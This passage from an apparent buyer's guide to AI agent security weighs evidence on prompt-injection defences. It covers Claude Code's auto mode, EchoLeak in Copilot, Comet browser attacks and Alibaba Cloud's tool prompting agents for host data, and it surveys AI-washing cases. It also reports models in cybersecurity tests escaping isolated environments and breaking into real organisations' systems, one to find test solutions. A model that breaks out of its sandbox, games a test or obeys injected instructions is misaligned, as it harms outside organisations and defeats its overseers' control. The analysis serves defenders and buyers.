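The main evidence on prompt injection was a commissioned test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic didn't see and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as the theft of private data or a fraudulent payment. The firm tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in the versions available on July 17, 2026. The Codex counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

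| Product and setting | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode, with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review (its own automatic approval) | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

Anthropic also reports an average of 0.09% for its latest models with auto mode off and no other safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, it means two of 2,160 attacks succeeded. The models resisted almost every attack unaided, which left at most a couple for auto mode to stop. The test is therefore good evidence that the Claude models resist this set of attacks, but it provides very little evidence about auto mode. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model more than a product's full set of safeguards.

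Trajectory Labs didn't adapt the attacks to auto mode either. It had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison with Codex was also slightly out of date when it was published, because OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before.

In another test from the same announcement, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. This measured the classifier more directly, because the result didn't depend on whether Claude would have resisted. The classifier at first missed 12% of the attacks. Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and the miss rate fell to 7%. Part of that improvement came from attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the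 attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

### How much 720 failures can rule out

By the earlier formula for independent attempts, the chance of no successes in 720 runs is (1 − p)⁷²⁰, where p is the success rate. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.4%. A higher rate would produce no successes less than 5% of the time, so 0.4% is a reasonable upper limit. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

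But ten runs of one scenario aren't ten independent tests. In Anthropic's own desktop test, for example, every successful attack on Opus 5 came from a single scenario out of 14. In the extreme case, all ten runs of a scenario would always have the same outcome. The test would then contain only 72 independent observations, and the upper limit would be about 4%. The appropriate limit is somewhere between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how much repeated runs of a scenario vary. (Many calculators use a stricter convention and give 0.5% and 5%.)

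Adding up the results for the three Claude models doesn't help much, because they were all tested on the same 72 scenarios. Both limits also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It found that 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company.

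These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A difference in how often the system flags sessions in each mode could therefore produce a gap like this one. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 63 sessions in each contained serious harm. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe.

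The users weren't comparable either. Auto mode was optional at the time, so people who chose it may have been doing different work from those who didn't. This could bias the result in either direction. Cautious developers might have kept manual approval for their riskiest systems, which would make manual approval look worse. But auto-mode sessions may have run longer, giving the agent more opportunities to do harm.

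A language model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The announcement doesn't give the number of sessions or compare the model's grades with human ones, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence that auto mode outperforms habitual approval, because people and the classifier judged the same commands.

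### A targeted attack

According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a targeted attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode on August 26, and the attack succeeded three, three and four times in three sets of five runs.

Five runs are too few for a precise estimate. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If the true rate were 15%, three or more successes would happen only about one time in 40, and at 95%, three or fewer would be about equally rare. If all three versions of the attack had the same success rate, the combined result of ten in 15 would narrow the range to about 38% to 88%. The 80% success rate reported in headlines came from the best of the three small samples.

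Even so, chance can't plausibly explain the difference from the Trajectory Labs result. If the attack worked 4% of the time, the highest rate compatible with that test, the probability of three or more successes in five runs would be about 1 in 1,700.

Both findings can be true because the tests measured different things. Trajectory Labs measured the average success rate of a fixed set of attacks. Rehberger searched for one weakness, then measured how often an attack exploiting it worked. A product can resist every attack in a fixed set and still fail against a different one. Rehberger's result doesn't show how much work the attack took or how likely an ordinary user is to meet one like it. He called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

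Rehberger's attack may also fall outside what Trajectory Labs tested, which was only indirect prompt injection. Willison first covered the attack in the context of prompt injection, but later agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic case, because the model never followed malicious instructions.

In a few runs, Claude noticed the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. A company can't rely on the agent to clean up after an attack if auto mode may block the clean-up as a dangerous action.

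### Anthropic's response

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed and closed the report as "Informative", so it didn't treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web page* gives Rehberger's paraphrase of the private reply, which described auto mode as a convenience that relies on a "best-effort classifier" and doesn't guarantee security. Anthropic didn't answer a request for comment from the news site The Register.

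Two releases in early September made automatic approval stricter. Version 2.1.257 stopped approving certain actions by default, including attempts to get around network restrictions, and began asking before the agent first reads a file outside its working folders. Version 2.1.259 added an option for unattended machines that denies any action that would otherwise need a person's approval. Crosley notes that there is nothing in the release notes about whether these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack. Apollo's retest doesn't settle this either, because it came before Rehberger's attack and used different attacks. Until someone repeats his attack on a current version, a buyer should assume that the weakness remains.

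### Two later tests by academic researchers

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode without an attacker. They gave three coding agents 128 routine maintenance tasks with vague instructions. One request, for example, was to delete old files from a range of projects, with no mention of whose files. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own.

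Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed, and blocked 19 of the 52 permitted actions. Codex's reviewer approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions. Each product judged only its own agent's actions, so we can't use these figures to rank the reviewers. Results also vary between runs. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's classifier on two other occasions, it approved 10 and then 16.

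The high miss rates partly result from how the researchers defined a mistake. Across the three products, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output, so the reviewers had no way to know those rules. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, Claude Code's classifier approved two of the 24 actions, down from 16, and blocked 2% of permitted actions instead of 42%. In complete reruns with the rules included, none of the agents attempted an out-of-scope action. Real users won't write rules as complete as ones taken from an answer key, but a sentence such as "delete only my own files in the test folder" takes little effort to write and helps both the agent and the classifier.

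Clear instructions help less when a harmless-looking command does something harmful. For *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a program the user asked for also deleted or overwrote a file it shouldn't have touched. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. That fell to 6.9% when they replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and checks the changes before making them permanent.

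Wu and colleagues designed the competing system and chose tasks that suit it. They also used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so 62.7% isn't an estimate for Claude Code as Anthropic sells it. But the test does show that the design is limited, because a classifier that sees only the text of a command can't reliably tell what the command will do.

### The wording that survives

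| Wording | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has "pretty much mitigated every attack" | False. Rehberger's attack succeeded in ten of 15 runs. |
| No attack succeeded in 720 attempts | True for each of three models on 72 scenarios in July 2026. It mostly describes the models, not auto mode. |
| Auto mode is safer than manual approval | Well supported for people who approve by habit, but not for people who read each request carefully. |
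| Auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety" | Consistent with all of the evidence. |

The last wording comes from *permission modes*, Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code, which also advises against using auto mode in place of review for sensitive operations. The wording is close to what Anthropic wrote in March. The August announcement included a similar warning, but only in its last paragraph, well below the claim that no attack had succeeded.

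A company that uses Claude Code can reasonably leave auto mode on for routine work, especially if its developers would otherwise turn off all checks. It should still have a person review changes to live systems, and use a sandbox to limit what the agent can reach when the classifier makes a mistake.

Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on almost every plan, and in late October Anthropic began making it the default in most of its other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers. The figures in the August announcement cover only Claude Code, so a buyer who gets auto mode in another app should ask Anthropic for test results from that app.

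## Check the record of incidents in use

Rehberger's attack on auto mode became public through his own write-up, because Anthropic had closed his report without treating it as a vulnerability. A buyer who checks only official security notices would miss it, so a search of a product's record has to cover several kinds of source.

### Where to search

The buyer should first read the vendor's security advisories and release notes, then search the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, in which each listed flaw has a public identification number. The search should cover the product's name and the names of its parts, such as the harness, its software libraries and any MCP servers.

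Searching for a product's components matters because a flaw in one of them may never appear under the product's name. Many toolkits for building agents, for example, use LiteLLM to connect to language models. In March 2026, attackers put a malicious version of LiteLLM on the public registry of Python software, where it stayed for three hours. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that time.

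A bug-bounty policy shows which reports the vendor will treat as security flaws. The buyer should check whether it covers prompt injection (hostile text in outside content) and what harm a researcher has to demonstrate. If the policy excludes prompt injection, a short list of advisories is weak evidence that the product is secure.

Researchers' own disclosures usually give the most detail, including a timeline of the vendor's replies. Many of these researchers work for competitors or security firms, so the buyer should read the vendor's answer too.

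Incident databases help find cases that the other searches miss. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* lists more than 7,000 entries and has a column for CVE numbers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with machine-written summaries, which need checking. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) mentions a temporary halt in AI training, but Anthropic's original disclosure of the same events mentions only a halt to cybersecurity tests. The summary may draw on later news, but a buyer can't tell without reading the originals.

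For each case, the buyer should note the version affected, what the attacker needed, what the finder demonstrated, whether anyone outside a test suffered harm, and who confirmed the fix.

### What a severity score measures

Most CVE entries come with a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let an outsider extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an e-mail, scored 9.3. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) lists the eight ratings used to calculate that score.

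| Question | Rating for EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network |
| How difficult are the conditions for the attack? | Low difficulty |
| What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None |
| Does a user have to do anything? | No |
| Does the damage reach beyond the flawed component? | Yes |
| How much private information can leak? | High |
| How much can the attacker alter? | Low |
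| How much can the attacker disrupt the service? | None |

A formula turns these ratings into the score. If the user had to click a link, the score would be 8.2, and the flaw would drop from "critical" to "high". With agents, the rating for user interaction is partly a matter of convention. The victim of EchoLeak didn't have to click on anything from the attacker, but did have to ask Copilot a question at some point.

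The score describes how easy an attack is and how bad its effects could be. It doesn't include the number of customers exposed or whether anyone has used the flaw.

A customer's settings can also change how severe a flaw is. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome that let other browser extensions make the agent read a user's mail and documents. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high by default and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking". A buyer therefore has to check whether a severity rating assumes the same permissions its own staff will use.

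### Why many agent flaws have no CVE

The CVE system works best for a distinct flaw in a numbered version of a program, because customers need to know which version to replace. Many agents run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can fix a flaw without any action by customers, so it has less practical need to publish a CVE entry. A flaw in a hosted product can still get a CVE. EchoLeak has one, and its entry in the vulnerability database GCVE is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service".

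Prompt injection also fits the CVE system badly because it is a general weakness of language models. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, this is why indirect prompt injection as such has no CVE and no single vendor can patch it. A specific way of using an injection to get data out of a specific product, such as EchoLeak, is easier to list.

A vendor may decide that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability, as Anthropic did with auto mode. A lack of CVE entries is therefore weak evidence that an agent is secure. A long list may be due partly to the vendor publishing more of its flaws.

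### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and files. Microsoft had given it several protections, including a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and limits on which websites the answer window could contact. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that got past all of them in turn.

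Copilot could read whatever the employee using it could read, and anyone who could e-mail that employee could give Copilot text to read. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

Researchers at the security company Aim built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft finished the fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on June 11. Customers did not have to do anything, but they had been exposed without knowing it for about four months after the report.

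Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, against a customer. Some descriptions can give the opposite impression. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use. SecurityWeek's headline, *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, accurately describes what the flaw made possible, but there was no known theft.

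EchoLeak shows buyers that a list of protections doesn't prove that they work together. The statement that there was no evidence of attacks is reassuring only if the vendor's logs would have revealed one. The hostile e-mail included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the e-mail, so the victim would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image.

### Perplexity's Comet browser

Perplexity advertised Comet as having "enterprise-grade security", according to Tom's Hardware. Comet worked inside the user's browser, where they might be logged in to mail, a bank and company systems. Text on any page it summarised, including a stranger's comment, could therefore influence an agent with access to those accounts.

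In August 2025 the browser company Brave published a demonstration in which a comment on the discussion site Reddit led Comet to give away access to the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, include a timeline of Perplexity's response:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 25 | Brave reports the flaw. |
| July 27 | Perplexity makes a first fix. |
| July 28 | Brave finds the fix incomplete. |
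| August 13 | The flaw appears to be fixed in Brave's final test. |
| August 20 | Brave publishes its findings. |
| Later | Brave finds that this kind of attack still isn't fully blocked, and reports it again. |

Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch* reports that Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data. Brave was building a competing browser agent, so it had a commercial interest in Comet's faults, but other researchers found similar problems.

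In October 2025, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) described how hidden text could make Perplexity's Comet browser show users phishing links. Perplexity raised its classification of the flaw after the report was published. PPC Land reports that Perplexity saw "no security impact" in another attack published around then and marked the reports of it "not applicable". In March 2026, Zenity Labs disclosed flaws in Comet that could expose local files and stored passwords. Expert Insights' *Perplexity Comet Flaws Let Attackers Hijack AI Browser, Access Password Vaults* (2026) reports that Perplexity had by then added hard boundaries, which are fixed limits on what the agent can reach.

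Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that Perplexity hired the security firm before launch, and that its testers warned Perplexity of four ways they had found to extract private information from a user's Gmail. The firm published this in February 2026, after the AI Agent Index had closed its research and recorded no third-party test of Comet. Buyers couldn't see the test before then, and it didn't prevent similar flaws from reaching users.

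All these findings were demonstrations by researchers, but they are strong evidence against the advertised security because several teams independently got past it. They also show why a buyer shouldn't accept a vendor's word that a flaw is fixed. Perplexity's first fix took two days, far less than Microsoft's for EchoLeak, but Brave was still finding gaps weeks later.

### Instructions from Alibaba Cloud's own tool

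In early December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning text written for AI agents. The developer had been using an agent to run ordinary queries about cloud services. After about an hour, some returned a long message asking the agent for the computer's login name, its internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task and instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) notes that the queries required none of this information.

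The claim was simply that this was the provider's official tool. Customers would reasonably expect it to return answers or error messages, and many harnesses would pass its output straight to the model. Any agent that used the tool and could contact outside addresses might have sent the information.

The developer's tests alone would have been weak evidence, because another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent prompts requesting data. No one is known to have supplied any. The developer didn't, and Alibaba Cloud hasn't disclosed whether it received data from anyone else.

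The company said they were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests. It promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts. Its explanation doesn't fully match the developer's tests, in which a single request triggered them, though the earlier heavy use may have had a lasting effect.

Here the hostile text came from a supplier the customer had chosen to trust. An allowlist of official tools wouldn't have stopped it, because the tool was genuine. Limits on what the agent could read and where it could send data would have reduced the exposure.

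### Injection attempts on the open web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) counted hostile instructions that other people had placed on public websites. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to exclude articles and tutorials about the subject.

They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million, and on 285 of 24.8 million sites. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table shows their purposes. Some have more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

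| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the AI system's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Only 13 of the 15,000 injections were meant to steal data, and nine of those targeted only the system's own instructions. Many of the rest came from site owners trying to keep automated visitors away. The total also overstates how many people were involved, because 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. A seller of security products who quotes 15,000 as a count of attacks would be misusing the figure.

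The researchers then tested whether such text works by having 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, a rate seen in smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept some of its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%, probably because the structure showed that the instruction was in a comment or a hidden field. A buyer of a browsing agent can ask the seller whether its harness gives the model plain text or keeps some of the page's structure.

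Google ran a similar search on several monthly versions of the same archive and published the results in 2026. It mostly found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and attempts to deter AI systems. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude and often looked like experiments. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the counts, so readers can't tell how many more attacks that was. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication.

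Both studies found that skilled attacks were rare on the public web in early 2026. But both searched for familiar phrases, which a skilled attacker avoids. The EchoLeak e-mail, for example, read like a normal business request to a human recipient. Neither study covered private mailboxes, and Google notes that the archive leaves out most social media. Someone buying a mail assistant therefore has the least public data about e-mail, the most important route for attacks on that product.

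### Criminal tools and known losses

Criminals are at least preparing to use the technique. The security company Proofpoint reported in July 2026 that sellers on closed forums were advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, including some that use calendar invitations. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) adds that some were offered by subscription. Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks, and an advertisement doesn't prove that a tool works or has buyers.

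There is no reliable public total of losses from indirect prompt injection, and confirmed cases appear to be few. In August 2026 OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, ranked prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models, based mainly on a vote by practitioners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* contrasts this ranking with the incident data. Invicti (2026) quotes OWASP as saying that in places "the vote and the data parted ways."

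The practitioners could be overestimating the danger, or the data could be missing many incidents. Researchers keep showing that the attacks work on real products, but a successful data theft can look like an ordinary answer from the agent, so victims may never report it. The ranking is a good reason to test an agent, but it isn't evidence of how often customers lose data.

Larger documented losses come from other kinds of attack. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records*, describes one criminal who used agents to automate more than 100 attacks, broke into 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 card records. The agents were the attacker's tools, so a company could have been a victim without having an agent of its own. The LiteLLM attack did reach people who build agents, but through a poisoned software package rather than text that an agent read. The package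 was downloaded 47,000 times, but automated systems often download the same package many times, so this isn't a count of victims.

### Failures without an attacker

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' real systems without anyone injecting instructions. The models were working on cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to stay inside isolated environments.

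OpenAI was testing its models in an environment where the only network access allowed was for installing software packages, through another company's program that OpenAI ran on its own systems. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the test's solutions. Signs of trouble had appeared weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

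Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access at three organisations. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. In the most serious case, a model accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data.

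Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but that isn't a failure rate for agents on sale, because the exercises asked the models to break into computers and both companies had switched off safeguards their products normally have.

These incidents are useful to a buyer because they show how isolation can fail. One environment had a flaw in its only permitted connection, and the other was described as isolated but wasn't. A seller who says an agent "runs in a sandbox" should provide a list of every permitted connection and the result of a recent attempt to get out. Someone also has to monitor the connections while the agent works, because a correct configuration can change.

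### What the record cannot show

Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found incidents dating back to April. The two affected organisations that it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. Before the review, the public record of those tests showed no incidents. An agent product with no known incidents may be secure, or it may have few users, poor logs or no researchers interested in it.

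A long record of incidents does not prove that a product is bad. Comet's record is long partly because at least four outside teams examined it. A lesser-known browser agent with the same weaknesses could have no entries.

Even a complete list of incidents isn't enough to estimate a product's risk without a measure of use. Suppose one mail assistant has ten known incidents and ten million users, and another has one incident and 10,000 users. The first has one incident per million users, and the second has 100 per million. Few vendors publish the figures needed for this calculation, such as how many tasks their agents perform or how many outside messages they read. Readers therefore can't rank products by incident counts, and a rise in incidents over time may reflect more use, more reporting or more attacks.

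The record is more useful for judging how a vendor handles reports. The buyer can ask the vendor for every injection report from the past year, including those closed without a fix, and ask how long each fix took and who retested it. With the vendor's permission, the buyer can also include published demonstrations in its own security test. This can reveal whether an attack the vendor says it fixed still works on the version for sale, which a database can't show.

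## Weigh the money behind a claim

A vendor's advertising, like its response to a bug report, depends partly on how much bad news would cost it. Many companies that sell agents are also raising money from investors, who pay for what agents may do in a few years. These companies can easily make the same claims to customers, who are paying for what the product does now.

### Valuations that assume future automation

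Anthropic shows how large investors' expectations have become. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* reports that the company took the first formal step towards a stock market listing in June 2026, days after closing a $65 billion funding round. The public filing followed in October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Part of the company's value therefore depends on automation that is still incomplete.

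The company also has large fixed costs. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in hand. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at $750 billion and adds that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. A company in that position has a reason to encourage long unsupervised runs, which use more tokens than short ones.

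That is an inference from incentives, since none of these figures shows that financing changed a particular product claim. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so it doesn't need to exaggerate to pay this year's bills. A start-up with six months of money left is under more pressure to exaggerate.

Debt can add to the pressure. Mills reports that Anthropic has warned that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others, force it to repay debt early and put its access to computing power at risk.

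Investment ratings aren't evidence about a product. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, rated Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 on June 2, 2026, although three of the score's five parts depended on disclosures that didn't yet exist.

### The Nate case

US prosecutors allege that Nate, a shopping app Albert Saniger founded in 2018, faked its automation to raise money. A user who found a pair of sneakers on any shop's website could press "buy", and Nate's AI would supposedly choose the size, fill in the address and payment details, and complete the purchase. Browsing agents do the same kind of work today.

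The Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* announced fraud charges against Saniger in April 2025. According to the indictment, he raised more than $40 million after telling investors that Nate could complete purchases "without human intervention", except in unusual cases. The AI actually completed "effectively zero percent" of purchases, and hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines made them by hand. StoneTurn, a consulting firm, reports that Saniger had claimed automation rates above 90%.

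The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued Saniger at the same time. The SEC alleges that Nate's engineers and others secretly processed orders by hand in connection with investor presentations, to make the app appear automated (The D&O Diary, 2025). Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025).

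Investors did ask about automation before they paid. The figures were on an internal dashboard, but Saniger allegedly restricted access and told employees the data was a trade secret. A buyer should be suspicious of a seller who advertises automation but won't disclose how often people step in.

An acceptance test might not reveal that people are secretly doing the agent's work, because people can complete purchases correctly too. Comparing response times is more likely to reveal it. The tester can send one request at noon, one at three in the morning and then 200 at once, and compare how long they take. A small team would fall behind on the 200, though an overloaded server might too. The buyer should also have the contract state how often the seller's staff or contractors complete tasks and what customer data they see, because hidden workers behind a mail assistant would be reading the company's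 mail.

### Other AI-washing cases

Lawyers call unfounded claims about AI products "AI washing", after "greenwashing", the term for false environmental claims. Global Investigations Review's *US enforcement agencies intensify scrutiny of AI washing* (2025) cites several of the earlier cases. The table compares the Nate case with three others.

| Case | Claim | Alleged reality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
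| Delphia and Global Predictions, investment advisers (SEC, March 2024) | Delphia's AI used clients' data to choose investments. Global Predictions was the first regulated AI financial adviser. | Delphia had no such ability, and Global Predictions couldn't support its claim. | Both settled, for $400,000 in total. |
| Presto, drive-through ordering (SEC, January 2025) | Presto's AI took customers' orders automatically. | Another company owned the speech technology, and the system needed a lot of human help. | Presto settled without a fine. |
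| Nate, shopping app (Justice Department and SEC, April 2025) | AI completed purchases without people. | Contractors and simple bots completed them. | The founder pleaded not guilty. |
| Air AI, telephone agent (Federal Trade Commission, August 2025) | The AI could replace customer service staff, and buyers would earn large sums. | The company misrepresented its services, likely earnings and refunds. | $18 million judgment, mostly suspended, and several bans |

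In between, the SEC brought its first such case over a privately held start-up. *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, by Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues, describes the June 2024 charges against Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment company Joonko. Raz also faced criminal charges.

The Air AI case is the closest of these to the agents now on sale. According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, accused the company of claiming that its tool could work autonomously and let buyers avoid hiring employees. In its announcement, the FTC (2025) also alleged that the owners had promised buyers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars.

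Under the March 2026 settlement, Air AI's operators must pay only $50,000 of the $18 million because they couldn't afford the rest. The FTC also banned them from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate evidence. The case is stronger evidence about the sales methods than about the agent, because many of the allegations concern earnings and refunds, and a settlement doesn't establish how well the technology worked.

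Enforcement came late in both cases. The FTC says Air AI's deception began by February 2023, two and a half years before the agency filed its complaint. According to Fortune (2025), the news site The Information reported Nate's use of human labour in 2022, three years before the charges. A seller with no enforcement record may not have attracted attention yet, and a buyer who relies on a regulator to recover its money may get little back.

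The law protects business customers as well as consumers. In *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, Fleischaker (2026) reports that many recent FTC cases involved claims made to other businesses, and that the same standards of evidence apply. A company that supplies misleading sales material to a reseller can also be liable. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, while Perkins Coie's *FTC Files New "AI Washing" Case* counted Air AI, in late August, as only the third under the Trump administration, so the two may be using different definitions. Both articles come from law firms that advise companies on such cases and therefore have some interest in making the legal risk look serious.

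Fleischaker also lists problems that the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, keeps finding in AI advertisements. Companies advertise features they haven't released, show demonstrations that the product can't consistently match, and support productivity claims with users' impressions instead of measurements. The division's decisions aren't legally binding, but they are public. A buyer can check for these problems by asking for the feature in a trial account, choosing the task for the demonstration, and asking who measured the time saved.

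### Agent washing

In June 2025 Gartner (2025), a large technology analyst firm, warned of "agent washing", the rebranding of assistants, chatbots and older automation software as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were "real".

That number is hard to check. Gartner's announcement contains neither a list of the 130 nor the criteria for choosing them, and "thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000, so the genuine share could be 6.5% or 1.4%. The estimate shows that analysts who follow the market thought rebranding was common in 2025, but a buyer can't use it to work out the odds that a particular product is genuine.

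Gartner also has interests on both sides, because it sells advice to executives who buy technology and to the companies that supply it. Warnings give buyers a reason to pay for advice, and forecasts of rapid growth help suppliers. The announcement advertised a Gartner report and a conference. In it, Gartner also predicted that 33% of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% would include "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026. The forecasts are consistent only if many of those agents don't count as agentic AI, so the figures depend on how loosely one uses the word "agent".

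Gartner's newer publications don't update the figure of 130. *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17% of organisations surveyed had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to within two years. Gartner (2026) wrote in May that most "agentic" features in supply chain planning software interpret questions and make recommendations, and that sellers promising complete autonomy before 2027 were overstating what was possible.

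Other analysts sell similar guidance. *Agentic AI Washing Is Real* (Mueller, 2026) promotes a Constellation Research report with a list of questions for identifying AI washing.

Part of Gartner's 2025 argument is out of date. Gartner wrote that models were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals on their own, but METR's time horizons for software tasks have since grown many times longer. A product that was a relabelled chatbot in June 2025 may have become an agent after its maker changed the model, so buyers should test the current version rather than rely on an old verdict.

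A simple test is to change a familiar request so that it requires different steps. If the product usually schedules a meeting by finding a free hour and sending an invitation, the tester can add that the colleague has already suggested two possible times in an earlier message. An agent should look for that message. Software that follows a fixed script will probably carry out its usual steps or stop.

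A product that fails this test may still be the better purchase. Gartner notes that many supposed uses for agents don't need one, and that ordinary automation suits simple, repetitive work. Ordinary automation can also be safer. A mail filter with fixed rules can't follow an instruction in a stranger's e-mail to forward a bank statement, because no language model chooses its actions. The fault is in charging an agent's price for such a product, or in letting staff assume it can handle cases it can't.

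### Advertising and legal filings

Companies write more cautiously when investors can sue them over the wording. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must publish a registration statement that describes the risks to its business. If the final version contains a false statement about something important, or is misleading because it omits something important, buyers of the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

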